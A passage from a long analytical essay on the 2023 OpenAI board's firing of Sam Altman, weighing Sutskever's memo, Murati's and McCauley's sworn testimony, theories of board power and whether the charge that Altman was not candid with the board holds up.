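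One was about ChatGPT. They wrote that OpenAI had released it as a research project to learn how useful its models were in conversation, and that the underlying model, GPT-3.5, had already been available for more than eight months. This is a good answer to what was probably Toner's most widely repeated example, but it does not address the Startup Fund or what Altman told Sutskever about Toner.

Taylor and Summers also argued that in six months of nearly daily contact they had found Altman "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues". Several readers of *OpenAI Helen Toner Speaks* objected that the dispute was about how he had treated the old board. Altman had just been fired for lack of candour, so he had strong reason to be candid with the new board. Taylor and Summers were also judging his openness partly from what he chose to tell them, as their predecessors had. And they had already declared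 full confidence in him and put him back on the board, so agreeing with Toner would have meant admitting they had made a mistake.

Still, they had much more contact with Altman than Toner and McCauley seem to have had. If he really was open with them, he could work openly with a board that paid close attention, which is some evidence that closer supervision might have worked in 2023.

### Deciding without hearing him

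A hearing would have helped the directors as well as Altman. They were relying heavily on a memo whose claims Sutskever had mostly not checked, and Altman had the strongest motive to find its errors. The directors' objection that any warning would have let him stop the vote is serious, but they could have asked him about the Startup Fund or the GPT-4 Turbo review at an ordinary board meeting without telling him that his job depended on the answers. They might then have been able to drop a complaint he could explain, and they would have had much stronger evidence against him if an answer was false.

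The need for secrecy also does not explain why the directors said so little after the vote, when Altman could no longer block it. Windows Central's *It was sort of amateur city* reported that Nadella has never received a clear explanation from them, and that he learned of the firing when someone pulled him out of a meeting. He told the jury on 11 May 2026 that he had not known about it beforehand and was "pretty surprised, to say the least".

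Nadella thought a director should have contacted him beforehand, since Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and strategic partner. When he did speak to board members, he could not get specifics, and he came to suspect there may have been some "jealousies". He testified that it was "amateur city, as far as I was concerned", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

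Nadella was not neutral, since Microsoft had billions at stake in OpenAI and was a defendant in Musk's lawsuit. The directors had no duty to consult an investor, and Nadella's talk of jealousy was a guess. But his complaint that nobody would give him specifics fits Altman's account of the call and the board's own vague announcement. The directors may have withheld specifics to protect the executives who had confided in them or to avoid a lawsuit. OpenAI still needed Microsoft's computing power after the firing, though, and the directors gave Nadella no reason to take their side.

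Without an explanation from the board, outsiders supplied their own. Within days, the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla blamed the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'", a movement whose members often worry about catastrophic risks from AI. His article, *OpenAI's Board Set Back the Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, also argued that impressive titles can give directors a false sense that they understand entrepreneurial innovation. Khosla's firm had invested in OpenAI, and he did not know why the board had acted. Toner later wrote that the directors "were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work". By then Khosla's theory had spread widely. The directors could have made it much harder to believe by giving even two or three examples, at the start, of the conduct that led them to remove Altman.

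### Could OpenAI's collapse have served its mission?

In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever recalled a meeting after the firing at which OpenAI's executives warned the directors that the company would not survive unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with the mission. He said Toner replied with something to the effect that it would be consistent, and he thought she had put it "even more directly than that". Sutskever could imagine extreme hypothetical circumstances in which she would be right, but he said that at that point the answer "was definitely 'No' for me".

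Toner has not disowned the remark. She told *The Wall Street Journal* in December 2023 that she made it in reply to an OpenAI lawyer, who warned that the firing might bring the company down and that she would breach her fiduciary duties if she did not resign immediately. She called this an "intimidation tactic". *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* (Robison, 2023) also quotes her as saying that the goal in firing Altman was "to strengthen OpenAI and make it more able to achieve its mission".

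Toner's remark was basically correct as an answer to the lawyer, since the directors' duty was to the mission. A charity that runs a hospital may close it if it is harming patients, or if another hospital would treat them better. OpenAI had accepted something similar in its Charter, where it said it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others build safe and beneficial AGI. But the executives in the room were worried about their staff and their own jobs, and they heard a director contemplate the end of the company within three days of helping to fire its leader.

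It is harder to say whether either of the hospital's conditions held in November 2023. The directors did not think OpenAI was so dangerous that the world would be better off without it. Toner said the firing was about trust, not AI safety. So on the directors' account, the case for accepting a collapse depended on somebody better taking over OpenAI's technology and people.

If OpenAI had collapsed, Microsoft would most likely have taken over its work. Nadella assured customers at the time that Microsoft had the data, intellectual property and capability to continue even if OpenAI disappeared. "It all just doesn't disappear," he testified. He had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who followed them, partly because he feared they would otherwise start a new company or join Google or xAI. The nonprofit would have had no say over their work at any of these companies. It would presumably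 have kept its models and code, but with few people left to develop them. A collapse would therefore probably have left Altman freer from a mission board than he was before the firing, which is a strong reason to think Sutskever was right.

A merger with Anthropic would have been different, because the Charter anticipated that OpenAI might stop competing with a safety-conscious rival and help it instead. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI partly over safety concerns. Sutskever testified that a merger was proposed that weekend and that Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. He did not know who had approached whom. He said he was "very unhappy about it", while the other directors were much more supportive, Toner most of all. Anthropic's leaders were excited but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended very quickly.

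Even with Anthropic willing, the directors might not have been able to complete a merger. According to *The New Yorker*, while OpenAI was closing its first Microsoft deal, Amodei discovered that the terms let Microsoft block any merger. If that provision was still in force in 2023, the directors would have needed Nadella's consent. They would also have needed OpenAI's researchers to work for a competitor, and most had given no sign of wanting to.

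All this assumes that the executives were right about the danger. Murati, the interim chief executive that weekend, still thinks they were. She told a Bloomberg conference in June 2026 that OpenAI would very probably have fallen apart if she had not acted quickly to bring Altman back (凤凰网科技, *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免*, 2026). This account makes her look better, since she had supplied much of the evidence against Altman before pushing for his return. Toner testified that Murati had been waiting to see which way the wind blew without realising that she was the wind. Toner has also suggested that employees may have heard only two options, Altman's return or the company's destruction (Entrepreneur).

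This point has some merit. The executives predicted a collapse that they could help cause or prevent, and many of them owned equity that a collapse would have made worthless. Sutskever also had a financial interest, which has grown in value since he left. He testified that he was not worried about his equity that weekend and that he signed the staff letter to try to save the company (Ortutay and O'Brien). Toner, as an independent director, had no equity to lose, but by the time she explained her remark, she had lost her seat and had her reputation to defend.

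But even if the executives partly created the danger, the directors should have considered it before they voted. Sutskever testified that he had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way" about the firing. He worked with those employees every day, and the outside directors knew them less well. If the outside directors shared his expectation, they did not knowingly endanger the mission, but they also failed to consider the largest risk to it.

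Marcus argues in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection* that the directors had acted in good faith and wanted OpenAI to survive. His proof is that they restored Altman, and most of them left the board, rather than let the company dissolve. He seems right about their motives, but Toner's principle gave them little leverage, because the executives could threaten a collapse that the directors were unwilling to accept.

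## The case that the board's control existed only on paper

On another view, the directors could never have removed Altman, even with stronger evidence or a clearer announcement. The board had formal control, so its vote was valid, but it lacked the practical power to make the removal last. Defenders and critics of the firing mostly assume instead that the directors could have succeeded if they had handled it better.

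The argument is that a dismissal by itself only ends the chief executive's authority to act for the company. It does not oblige employees to stay, investors to put in more money, or a supplier to provide more computing than its contract requires. If they prefer the departing leader, they can rebuild the business around him elsewhere, leaving the board in control of the original company but not of the business it meant to govern.

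How much an organisation keeps when its leader or staff leave depends on what it owns. If the trustees of a housing charity dismiss its manager, the charity still has its buildings and its tenants still owe rent. Much of OpenAI's value lay in the work its researchers would go on to do with Microsoft's computers, and nearly all of those researchers had threatened to leave.

The directors, however, could change the board's membership without anyone else's cooperation, so they had practical power over who sat on it even while they were losing power over the chief executive's job.

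### A board with one move

On 22 November 2023, just after the deal for Altman's return, Zvi Mowshowitz (2023) argued in *OpenAI: The Battle of the Board* that the board's only real power was to choose the chief executive and its own members. In a dispute with Altman, it could only fire him or keep him. Firing is disruptive and expensive, so a chief executive can protect himself by making it even more disruptive and expensive, or can bet that the directors won't dare. Mowshowitz thought Altman had done this over several years, partly by hiring people who would be loyal to him, though he was largely guessing about Altman's intentions.

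Legally, the board could do more than fire Altman. It could set policy and vote on large transactions, as it had with the Helion energy deal. But the directors relied on Altman to tell them what was happening and to carry out their decisions. If he failed to do either, they would soon have to decide whether to fire him.

A reader replying to Mowshowitz went further, arguing that if a leader can take most of the staff with him, a major funder will rehire them, and outsiders the organisation depends on prefer his plans, then "the organization needs you more than you need it". Such a leader has control as long as the swing director is unwilling to destroy the organisation. Sutskever was the swing director when the board voted, and in the end the other three directors were also unwilling to let OpenAI collapse.

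### Superstar chief executives

*Superstar CEOs and Corporate Law* (Hamdani and Kastiel, 2023), published five months before the crisis, gives reasons to doubt that shareholding is a good guide to a chief executive's power. Altman's lack of equity may therefore have made him seem easier to remove than he was. The article defines a superstar as a chief executive whom investors and the market believe to be uniquely able to make the company succeed. That belief gives him power as long as people hold it, even if it is wrong.

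Directors hesitate to reject a chief executive's plans or punish his misconduct when they think losing him would hurt the company more. Even directors who are not his friends and do not fear retaliation may hesitate for this reason, so appointing more independent directors may not help.

Hamdani and Kastiel use Netflix as an example. In 2013, Reed Hastings was both chairman and chief executive, and 73 per cent of voting shareholders supported a non-binding proposal to separate the jobs. Shareholders backed 25 governance proposals by majority vote between 2013 and 2020, and Netflix consistently disregarded them. Hastings owned less than 2 per cent of the shares, but investors kept re-electing him. In January 2024, according to Oxford Law Blogs (2025), Delaware's Court of Chancery quoted Hamdani and Kastiel when it explained why it treated Musk as Tesla's controlling shareholder in a case about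 his pay.

The theory needs some adjustment to fit OpenAI, because it mainly explains why directors fail to act, and the former directors did act. They evidently did not think Altman was irreplaceable, but they needed the cooperation of people outside the boardroom who behaved as though he was.

Hamdani and Kastiel also describe limits on a superstar's power. He loses it when the market loses faith in him, and investors will not tolerate him once the harm he does exceeds his special contribution to the company's value. They mention Apple, which pushed out Steve Jobs in the 1980s. But investors mostly count harm in money, while a mission board also has to count harm to the mission, including the loss of information it can trust. So the board may want to remove a chief executive long before his investors do, and it can expect little help from them until they agree. OpenAI's directors seem to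 have been in this position in November 2023.

If this explanation is right, the board's weakness was specific to Altman and perhaps temporary. The same directors might have been able to dismiss a less admired chief executive, or Altman himself after a serious commercial failure.

### Profit incentives inside the company

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, offers a less personal explanation. It builds on the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who argued that public companies tend to abandon their social commitments. Each small shareholder feels little responsibility for the result of a takeover, so even people with scruples may sell to a bidder who promises higher profits by behaving worse. Directors who want to keep control then adopt the profitable policy themselves. One remedy is to shift power from shareholders to a protected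 board.

OpenAI did roughly that, but the chapter argues that it had guarded against the wrong people. OpenAI could not pay for scarce talent and computing entirely in cash, so it gave employees and Microsoft claims on its future profits. This made them "superstakeholders": they wanted profits as much as any shareholder did, and OpenAI could not operate without them. Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its servers. When the board tried to use its authority, it had to give in or risk destroying the company. Gadinis (2026), in slides for a law class, similarly dates the start of "parallel power centers" to 2019, when OpenAI created the for-profit business.

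On this account, replacing Altman would not have solved the problem, because his successor would have led the same employees and depended on the same supplier. The chapter predicts a similar drift at Anthropic. It considers paying employees in shares tied to safety results, but acknowledges that safety is hard to measure and that some dangers may appear long after the shares are paid out. It also describes its account of what happened inside OpenAI as speculative. The employees' large financial interest is a reason to suspect their motives, but it does not prove what those motives were.

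Toner and McCauley came to a similar conclusion from experience. They wrote in *The Economist* that self-governance could not reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives, and they called for government regulation of AI companies. Regulation would address part of the problem, because a law that covered both OpenAI and Microsoft would still apply to the work of researchers who moved to Microsoft to escape a board's decision.

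Their conclusion was also convenient for them, since it put less of the blame on how they had handled the firing. The events of November 2023 cannot show that profit incentives were decisive, because loyalty to Altman, or anger at a board that would not explain itself, could have produced the same revolt. It would help to know what the staff would have done if they had owned no equity, or if the directors had published their reasons on the first day.

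### Could the law have backed the board up?

Aprill, Loui and Horwitz (2024) found in *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* that OpenAI had built its legal structure carefully. The partnership agreement that put the mission ahead of profit even followed tax guidance that did not strictly apply to it. They thought that if the directors really were worried about supervising Altman, the board had acted responsibly. But it seemed to them that Altman had gathered so much power in the company and in Silicon Valley "that he was in charge and not the board".

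Aprill and colleagues attributed this partly to weak enforcement. Investors and employees had strong reasons to press for profit, while few people besides the attorneys general, whose budgets were stretched, could sue on the charity's behalf. Former directors might be able to, and it was unclear whether anyone else had standing. Aprill and colleagues doubted that former directors would want to sue, and expected protecting the charity's interests to be "a heroic task".

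This was too pessimistic in at least one respect. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have left the nonprofit with a large shareholding but no control. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) recounts that OpenAI dropped that part of the plan in May 2025, after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The nonprofit kept the right to appoint every director of the new company. So its formal control mattered when a public authority was prepared to insist on it. But while an attorney general can withhold the legal approval a restructuring needs, none could have ordered OpenAI's researchers to keep working for Murati or Shear.

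### Too much power, or power of the wrong kind

Fried and Reiter argue that the board had too much power, not too little. In their view, directors who answered to nobody nearly wiped out the company and its investors, and harmed their own mission. Altman stayed, while Murati and Sutskever, both reportedly more concerned about safety, eventually left and started competing companies. Toner and McCauley had also noted in *The Economist* that senior safety staff left after Altman's return.

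They compare OpenAI with the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought it in 2000, it agreed to an independent board with authority to protect the brand's social mission. In July 2021 that board announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Boycotts, divestment and lawsuits followed, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value during the dispute. But Unilever still controlled operations, and in 2022 it did the opposite of what the directors wanted by giving the licensee what it needed to sell the ice cream in Israel indefinitely.

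The comparison probably does more than Fried and Reiter intend to support the view that the board's control existed only on paper. In both companies, the directors could start a crisis but could not decide how it ended, because other people controlled what the company needed to keep operating. That is a problem for a mission board, which needs to be able to change what a company does without wrecking it.

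Fried and Reiter's judgment that OpenAI's directors defeated their own purpose depends partly on the assumption that the directors fired Altman over safety, which Toner denies. Murati and Sutskever might also have left even if nobody had tried to remove him. Fried and Reiter thank Larry Summers for comments on the paper. He was hardly a detached reader, since he joined the replacement board, but that does not make their argument wrong.

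Hwang and Lund (2025), in *Nonprofit Enterprise*, see the same weakness as an advantage. They argue that a nonprofit has no shareholders to restrain its leaders, but employees who believe in its purpose can do so instead. In their view, OpenAI's staff stopped a misguided board from endangering the mission. They contrast this with Amazon, which refused when more than 450 employees signed a letter in 2018 demanding that it stop selling facial recognition software to the police.

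This usefully challenges the idea that a board should always prevail. If directors can misjudge the mission, somebody should be able to stop them. But Hwang and Lund, relying mainly on press accounts, wrote that little more than "bruised egos" justified the firing, and the later sworn testimony makes that hard to accept. Hwang and Lund also acknowledged that enforcement by employees can itself harm an organisation. Employees who can overrule a mistaken board can also overrule a correct one, and at OpenAI most of them had to choose without knowing the directors' reasons.

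### The check partly worked

The board did win some concessions. Altman was off the board for nearly four months and had to accept an investigation, and D'Angelo kept his seat. A few days after the deal, Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn't over just yet* (2023) suggested that the new board and the promised investigation could still cause problems for Altman.

The directors could win these concessions because only they could elect their successors, and because Altman preferred to return. He could go to Microsoft, perhaps with most of the staff, but the nonprofit would keep its legal control of OpenAI. Both sides therefore had practical power, although the directors had less. If the directors' control had existed only on paper, Altman would have had no reason to bargain with them over the board.

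The removal may also have prevented Altman from taking control of the board. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, whom Willison (2023) quoted the day after the deal, argued that expelling Toner would have given Altman a temporary majority, which he could have made permanent by appointing directors who agreed with him. With Toner gone, Altman and Brockman would have needed only one of the other three directors. Sutskever was the most likely to side with them, but he was already thinking about removing Altman, so Altman may have been further from a reliable majority than Gwern thought.

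In November 2023, Altman and Brockman held two of the six seats. At the end of 2025, Fried and Reiter counted eight directors on the foundation's board, with Altman and seven independents but not Brockman. That is a real change in formal control, but if Hamdani and Kastiel are right, independent directors may still defer to a chief executive whom everyone thinks the company needs.

A more promising change may be that the board no longer has to choose between dismissing Altman and doing nothing. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, reported that the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, even one that meets OpenAI's safety thresholds. Its chairman, Zico Kolter, does not sit on the commercial company's board. Staff and investors would have much less reason to abandon OpenAI over a delayed product than over the loss of its leader, so the committee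 might be able to keep a halt in place.

It would still have to be willing to use that power. Normally, the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release. Aprill told Stokel-Walker that the 2025 settlement protected the charity better than OpenAI's earlier proposals would have. But she said that many of the foundation's directors also serve on the commercial board, and that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

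## Does the evidence support the charge about candour?

A board's inability to remove its chief executive matters most when the board had good reason to try. The former directors publicly gave one reason: Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". This charge is narrower than people often assume, because it covers only Altman's communications with the board. An executive can be difficult to work for, or tell colleagues things that are untrue, and still be candid with his directors. Much of the evidence that has emerged since 2023 concerns what Altman told colleagues.

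The charge raises three separate questions: whether Altman misled colleagues, whether he misled the board, and whether either was serious enough to justify dismissing him. Who saw or heard what also matters, because much of the evidence traces back to one person, Mira Murati.

### Sutskever's memo

By autumn 2023, Sutskever was discussing Altman with the three independent directors. One of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. Sutskever responded with the 52-page memo. On the first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of "pitting his execs against one another". He had already made these accusations to the directors in conversation, and he thought they should dismiss Altman.

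Lawyers for Musk and OpenAI questioned Sutskever about the memo in a pretrial deposition on 1 October 2025. He testified that he had been "pretty careful" and had wanted to "paint a picture from a large number of small pieces of evidence". Most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Murati. He sent the memo only to D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley, in an email set to disappear, but a copy survived and became an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit.

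Sutskever also sent the board a similar memo criticising Brockman. His lawyers have a copy, but Musk's lawyers complained at the end of the deposition that they did not have one. The case against Brockman, whom the same four directors removed from the board, is therefore much harder to judge than the case against Altman.

Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, repeatedly asked Sutskever how he knew what he had written in the memo. For example, his claim that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour came from Murati, who was passing on a conversation with Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive. Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. Murati was also his source for the claim that Stripe had essentially fired Brockman, and he never asked Brockman about it.

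In another section, Sutskever accused Altman of "subtle retaliation" after Murati gave Altman critical feedback. A colleague, Diane Yoon, had attended meetings between the two and could have confirmed or corrected Murati's account, but Sutskever did not speak to her. In the memo, he had suggested that the directors might want to talk to certain people, including Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder. He did not know whether they had, and he recalled no discussion with the other directors about speaking to anyone he had named. When Eddy asked why he had not spoken to these people himself, he answered, "It didn't occur to me."

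Sutskever said he had "fully believed" what Murati told him and had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this". He still thought second-hand knowledge could be very useful, but called it "an invitation for further investigation".

These are large concessions. Ten deceptions reported by ten different people can still show a pattern if a few of the reports are wrong, but if one person reports all ten, the pattern depends on her reliability. This makes the memo's length a poor guide to its strength. Screenshots help because they record what someone typed at the time, but whoever collects them chooses which ones to keep, and a message in which Murati describes a conversation is still only her account of it.

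Some of the memo comes from Sutskever's own experience. He said Altman had told him and Jakub Pachocki, one of the senior researchers who later resigned over the firing, conflicting things about how the company would be run. Sutskever heard one version directly from Altman and presumably learned the other from Pachocki.

Another example concerned Dario Amodei, who had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting these conditions. That sounds more like indecision than lying, and the dispute must have been years old by 2023, because Amodei had long since left to found Anthropic.

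### Sutskever at the trial

Testifying in person on 11 May 2026, Sutskever confirmed that he had accused Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof of alleged* (2026). He did not withdraw the charge, and added that such conduct did not serve "any grand goal", such as building safe AGI.

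Sutskever had reasons to soften his testimony. He told the court that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion, and Musk was using the evidence about Altman's honesty to attack the company. In his deposition he had guessed that OpenAI was also paying his legal fees. WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* describes him as defending the company while standing by what he had done. Repeating the accusation had no obvious benefit for him, so he probably believes it. But his belief does little to confirm the episodes he knew about only from Murati.

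Accounts differ slightly on how Sutskever gathered his evidence. Reuters reported that he had spent about a year gathering it for the board. In his deposition, he said he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year but had put the memo together after a director asked for it. The difference matters because someone who spends a year looking for lies will probably collect some ambiguous statements too. On either account, he was not a neutral investigator, and he also told the jury that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time".

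### GPT-4 Turbo and the deployment safety board

The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, a newer version of GPT-4, is the best place to test the memo, because Murati has since given her own account under oath. The jury watched her recorded deposition on 6 May 2026. From her testimony, Sutskever's and McCauley's, the sequence seems to have been:

1. Altman told Murati that OpenAI's legal department had decided the model did not need to go through the deployment safety board (DSB).
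2. Murati checked with Jason Kwon, a lawyer who had joined OpenAI in 2021 as general counsel.
3. Kwon's account did not match Altman's.
4. To be safe, Murati made sure that the model went through the DSB anyway.
5. She gave Sutskever screenshots about the episode, and he put them in a section of the memo about Altman "lying to Mira" over Kwon's opinion.
6. The independent directors saw screenshots and counted the episode among their reasons for firing Altman.

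Peters (2026) reported in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* that a lawyer asked Murati whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling her the truth. "No," she said. She testified that she had compared Kwon's account with Altman's and that they were "not the same thing".

Murati could testify first-hand to what Altman and Kwon each told her, but not to what Kwon or anyone else in the legal department had told Altman. Whether Altman lied depends on what they had told him. Kwon may have given Altman a loose answer and Murati a more careful one. Altman may have heard "probably not" as "no", or he may have invented the lawyers' approval because he wanted the model out quickly.

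Kwon could clear up much of this, but the public knows his side mainly through Murati. He now works under Altman as OpenAI's chief strategy officer, so his account would be more convincing if he supported her than if he contradicted her.

Sutskever could not clarify any of these points. He had not spoken to Kwon about the matter, and he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the DSB or whether Altman had wanted it to. He had thought at the time that he knew Altman's position, but said, "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it." He told Eddy that he had since learned no facts that changed his view, so he had found no reason to think Murati was wrong. But he had not checked her account before accusing Altman of lying.

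Those questions were a large part of OpenAI's answer. Eddy suggested that the review had taken place and that Altman might never have opposed it. Altman's own answer at the trial was more general. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* reports that he called himself "an honest and trustworthy business person" and blamed misunderstandings. Neither statement contradicts Murati's account of what he told her.

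OpenAI has a good point about the safety review. Musk's lawyer had asked his expert witness, David Schizer, to assume that Altman released GPT-4 Turbo without one. If Murati's testimony is right, Schizer's condemnation rested partly on a false assumption. However, the model went through the DSB at least partly because Murati had checked what Altman told her, so the review is not evidence that he told the truth.

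Altman probably told Murati something untrue about the lawyers' position. She heard it herself, checked it at the time, and later testified to it under oath. It is much less certain that he knew it was untrue.

### What Altman told his colleagues

Murati also testified to concerns beyond GPT-4 Turbo. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust among* (2026) quotes her describing her concern as "Sam saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". She said he was "creating chaos" and had at times been deceptive with her and others. A lawyer asked whether, by the autumn of 2023, she had perceived Altman as candid with her, and Dupré reports that she replied, "Not always." She agreed that he had undermined her as chief technology officer and pitted executives against one another.

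Bloomberg instead reports Murati as recalling that Musk was "creating chaos". This is probably a slip for Altman, since she had complained to him in writing that constant panic over projects and people was causing "chaos and churn".

That complaint was in a document dated 30 September 2022, which *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) quotes. Murati seems to have shared it directly with Altman. She asked him to raise his concerns with her in person: "I don't want to find out from others". She also objected that he would tell her a team was failing while admitting he did not know what was going on and might be wrong. When he was unsure, she wrote, he should ask her for detailed reviews until he understood the situation.

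The document is useful because Murati wrote it more than a year before the firing and long before any lawsuit, so she cannot have shaped it to fit either. It supports her account of a chief executive who went around his managers and kept changing their priorities. But its complaints are about poor management, and Murati does not accuse Altman of lying in any of those that Field quotes. The document therefore supports the memo's claims about undermining executives better than the claim about dishonesty.

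Murati had reason to criticise Altman, since she now runs a competing company, Thinking Machines Lab. But she also testified that she had wanted him to remain chief executive and that her criticism was "completely management related", which she is unlikely to have said if she simply wanted to damage him. Sutskever's testimony that the two of them had discussed Altman's removal for a long time is harder to reconcile with hers. Perhaps she discussed it without ever favouring it, or favoured it until she saw what it did to the company.

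The claim that Altman misled colleagues is well supported. Murati swore to it from direct experience, and Sutskever says Altman did something similar to him and Pachocki. The claim that Altman lied to them systematically and on purpose is less well supported, because his admitted fear of conflict could have caused many of the same contradictions.

### What Altman told the board

The memo was only part of the case against Altman. It was mostly about how he treated executives, while the board's public charge was about how he treated the board. The directors also had their own experiences to draw on, several of which had nothing to do with Murati.

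A lawyer put six incidents to McCauley in her deposition, and she confirmed each as a factor in the firing. Heath (2026) published the exchange in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* after the court unsealed it. The lawyer described the incidents and McCauley mostly agreed, so words such as "misrepresentation" were the lawyer's. Her answers are good evidence of what the directors had in mind, but they contain little detail about what happened.

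| Incident | Who was missing accurate information | Nature of the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Slow progress on adding an AI safety expert to the board | Nobody in particular | Resistance to oversight |
| Three enhancements to GPT-4 that Altman said had safety approval | The board | False statement |
| A GPT-4 test in India without joint safety review | The board | Omission |
| The release of ChatGPT | The board | Omission |
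| Altman's claim that McCauley wanted Toner to leave the board | Sutskever, as a director | False statement |
| Altman's claim that lawyers had exempted GPT-4 Turbo from review | Murati | False statement |

Only one of the three alleged false statements went to the whole board, and it may be the most important. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, dates it to winter 2022. Altman told the directors that the joint safety body had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, and Toner later learned that the body had approved only one. This fits the board's announcement almost exactly, because it was a specific statement about a safety process, made to the people responsible for overseeing it.

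The claim should be fairly easy to check, because a review body would normally keep some record of its decisions, and a record would be far better evidence than anyone's memory of a board meeting. Toner presumably had some basis for her correction, but the public has seen only her conclusion and McCauley's brief confirmation, not the approvals themselves. Altman may also have confused approvals he expected with approvals he had. The evidence favours the directors here but does not prove that he meant to deceive them.

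The India test is a weaker example. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Microsoft ran it without the safety body's approval. The charge against Altman is that he did not tell the board, which assumes he knew about the test at the time. If he did, the omission was serious, because a safeguard had failed and the directors believed it was working.

McCauley's list shows that she was the director whom Altman had allegedly quoted as saying that Toner should leave, which the reporting on Toner's testimony had left open. Her denial that she said this is first-hand. The evidence for what Altman said is weaker, because he allegedly made the statement to Sutskever, who did not remember the specifics when Eddy asked about his discussion with Altman over Toner's seat. If the account is right, Altman tried to influence who sat on the board by misleading one of its members, which is arguably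 worse than misleading all of them about a product.

Toner described a similar episode involving D'Angelo, whose company, Quora, had a product called Poe that used language models from OpenAI and its competitors. The directors had agreed that a conflict of interest became unacceptable if a director was closely involved with a company training its own competing models, which Quora was not doing. Even so, Altman emailed the board in April 2023 to suggest that D'Angelo's conflict had grown too large and that he needed to step down. Brockman then offered a different reason, that D'Angelo being both a customer and a director was causing communication problems inside OpenAI.

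Toner persuaded Altman by phone that he should first talk to D'Angelo about the communication problems, and Altman said he would. She testified that she later found out Altman either never had the conversation or complained only that Poe used models from Anthropic, a competitor. She concluded that Altman and Brockman were looking for an excuse to remove a director who had become more active.

Toner witnessed Altman's promise, and the emails should show what reasons he and Brockman gave. But she was not present for whatever Altman said to D'Angelo, and her explanation of the motive is an inference, though a reasonable one, because the stated reason changed and did not meet the directors' test. Altman could reply that he had a real concern about D'Angelo, handled it badly and then dropped it.

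Some of the other complaints are not really about candour. Toner said Altman stalled when the board was trying to appoint an AI safety expert, and proposed candidates with commercial start-up experience instead. That may have been a bad way to fill a board meant to protect a nonprofit's mission, but a chief executive can openly prefer one kind of director to another. She also objected when he suggested he might give several hundred thousand dollars to the campaign of Will Hurd, whom he expected to return to the board. Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo told him this was inappropriate, and he dropped the idea. It suggests he did not respect the board's independence enough, but he had told the directors about it.

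The evidence that Altman did not tell the directors things they should have known is fairly strong. Three former directors swore that the board had no notice of ChatGPT's release, and Toner testified that the board learned who owned the Startup Fund only after investors questioned D'Angelo about it at a dinner. The evidence that Altman told directors false things is moderate. It comes from sworn testimony by the people he allegedly misled, which is much better than the memo's second-hand reports, but these people had also voted to fire him and had their decision to defend. On balance, their charge that he was not *consistently* candid seems to have been right.

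### Was this enough to dismiss him?

Murati's position is the hardest to reconcile with a simple answer. She says Altman deceived her, and her evidence did much to bring about the firing, yet she wanted him to stay and pressed the directors for a fuller justification. The executive with the clearest first-hand complaint apparently did not think it disqualified him, which is some reason to doubt that it did.

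But Murati was better able than the directors to cope with a chief executive she could not fully trust. When Altman told her the lawyers had exempted GPT-4 Turbo, she could ask Kwon and send the model for review regardless of the answer. A part-time director who heard the same thing would have had no particular reason to doubt it, and could not easily have asked Kwon without Altman finding out. Conduct that irritates an executive can therefore be a serious problem for a board, which is probably the best argument that Altman's lapses were grave enough, even though most of them caused no visible harm.

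The charge is weaker if the directors could have found things out for themselves. They did learn that only one of the GPT-4 enhancements had been approved, and D'Angelo found out by email who owned the Startup Fund. If they had regularly seen the Deployment Safety Board's decisions, they would have needed to rely much less on Altman's word about safety reviews. The law firm WilmerHale later attributed the firing to a loss of trust, but did not think Altman's conduct required it.

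On the public evidence, dismissal was a defensible response but not the only reasonable one. The order in which the directors did things is harder to defend. According to Field, Toner testified that the concerns Murati and Sutskever raised had materially advanced the board's own. So the evidence that helped persuade the directors to act included a memo whose author had not checked its main source and knew of no plan by the directors to check it.

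The directors could have tested parts of the charge at fairly low risk. The Deployment Safety Board's records would have shown whether GPT-4 Turbo went through review, and Murati could have told them exactly what she had heard from Altman and what from Kwon. Calling Kwon, Lightcap and Yoon would have been even more useful, but all three worked for Altman, and any of them might have told him.

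## Why nearly all the staff sided with Altman

OpenAI's staff had seen almost none of this evidence when they had to take sides in November 2023. They had a short announcement and a weekend of rumours to go on when they were asked to sign a letter on Monday morning, and about 97 per cent of them signed. An employee who thought the directors were right could also have had good reasons to sign, so the signatures do not by themselves show how many staff had confidence in Altman.

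### The letter

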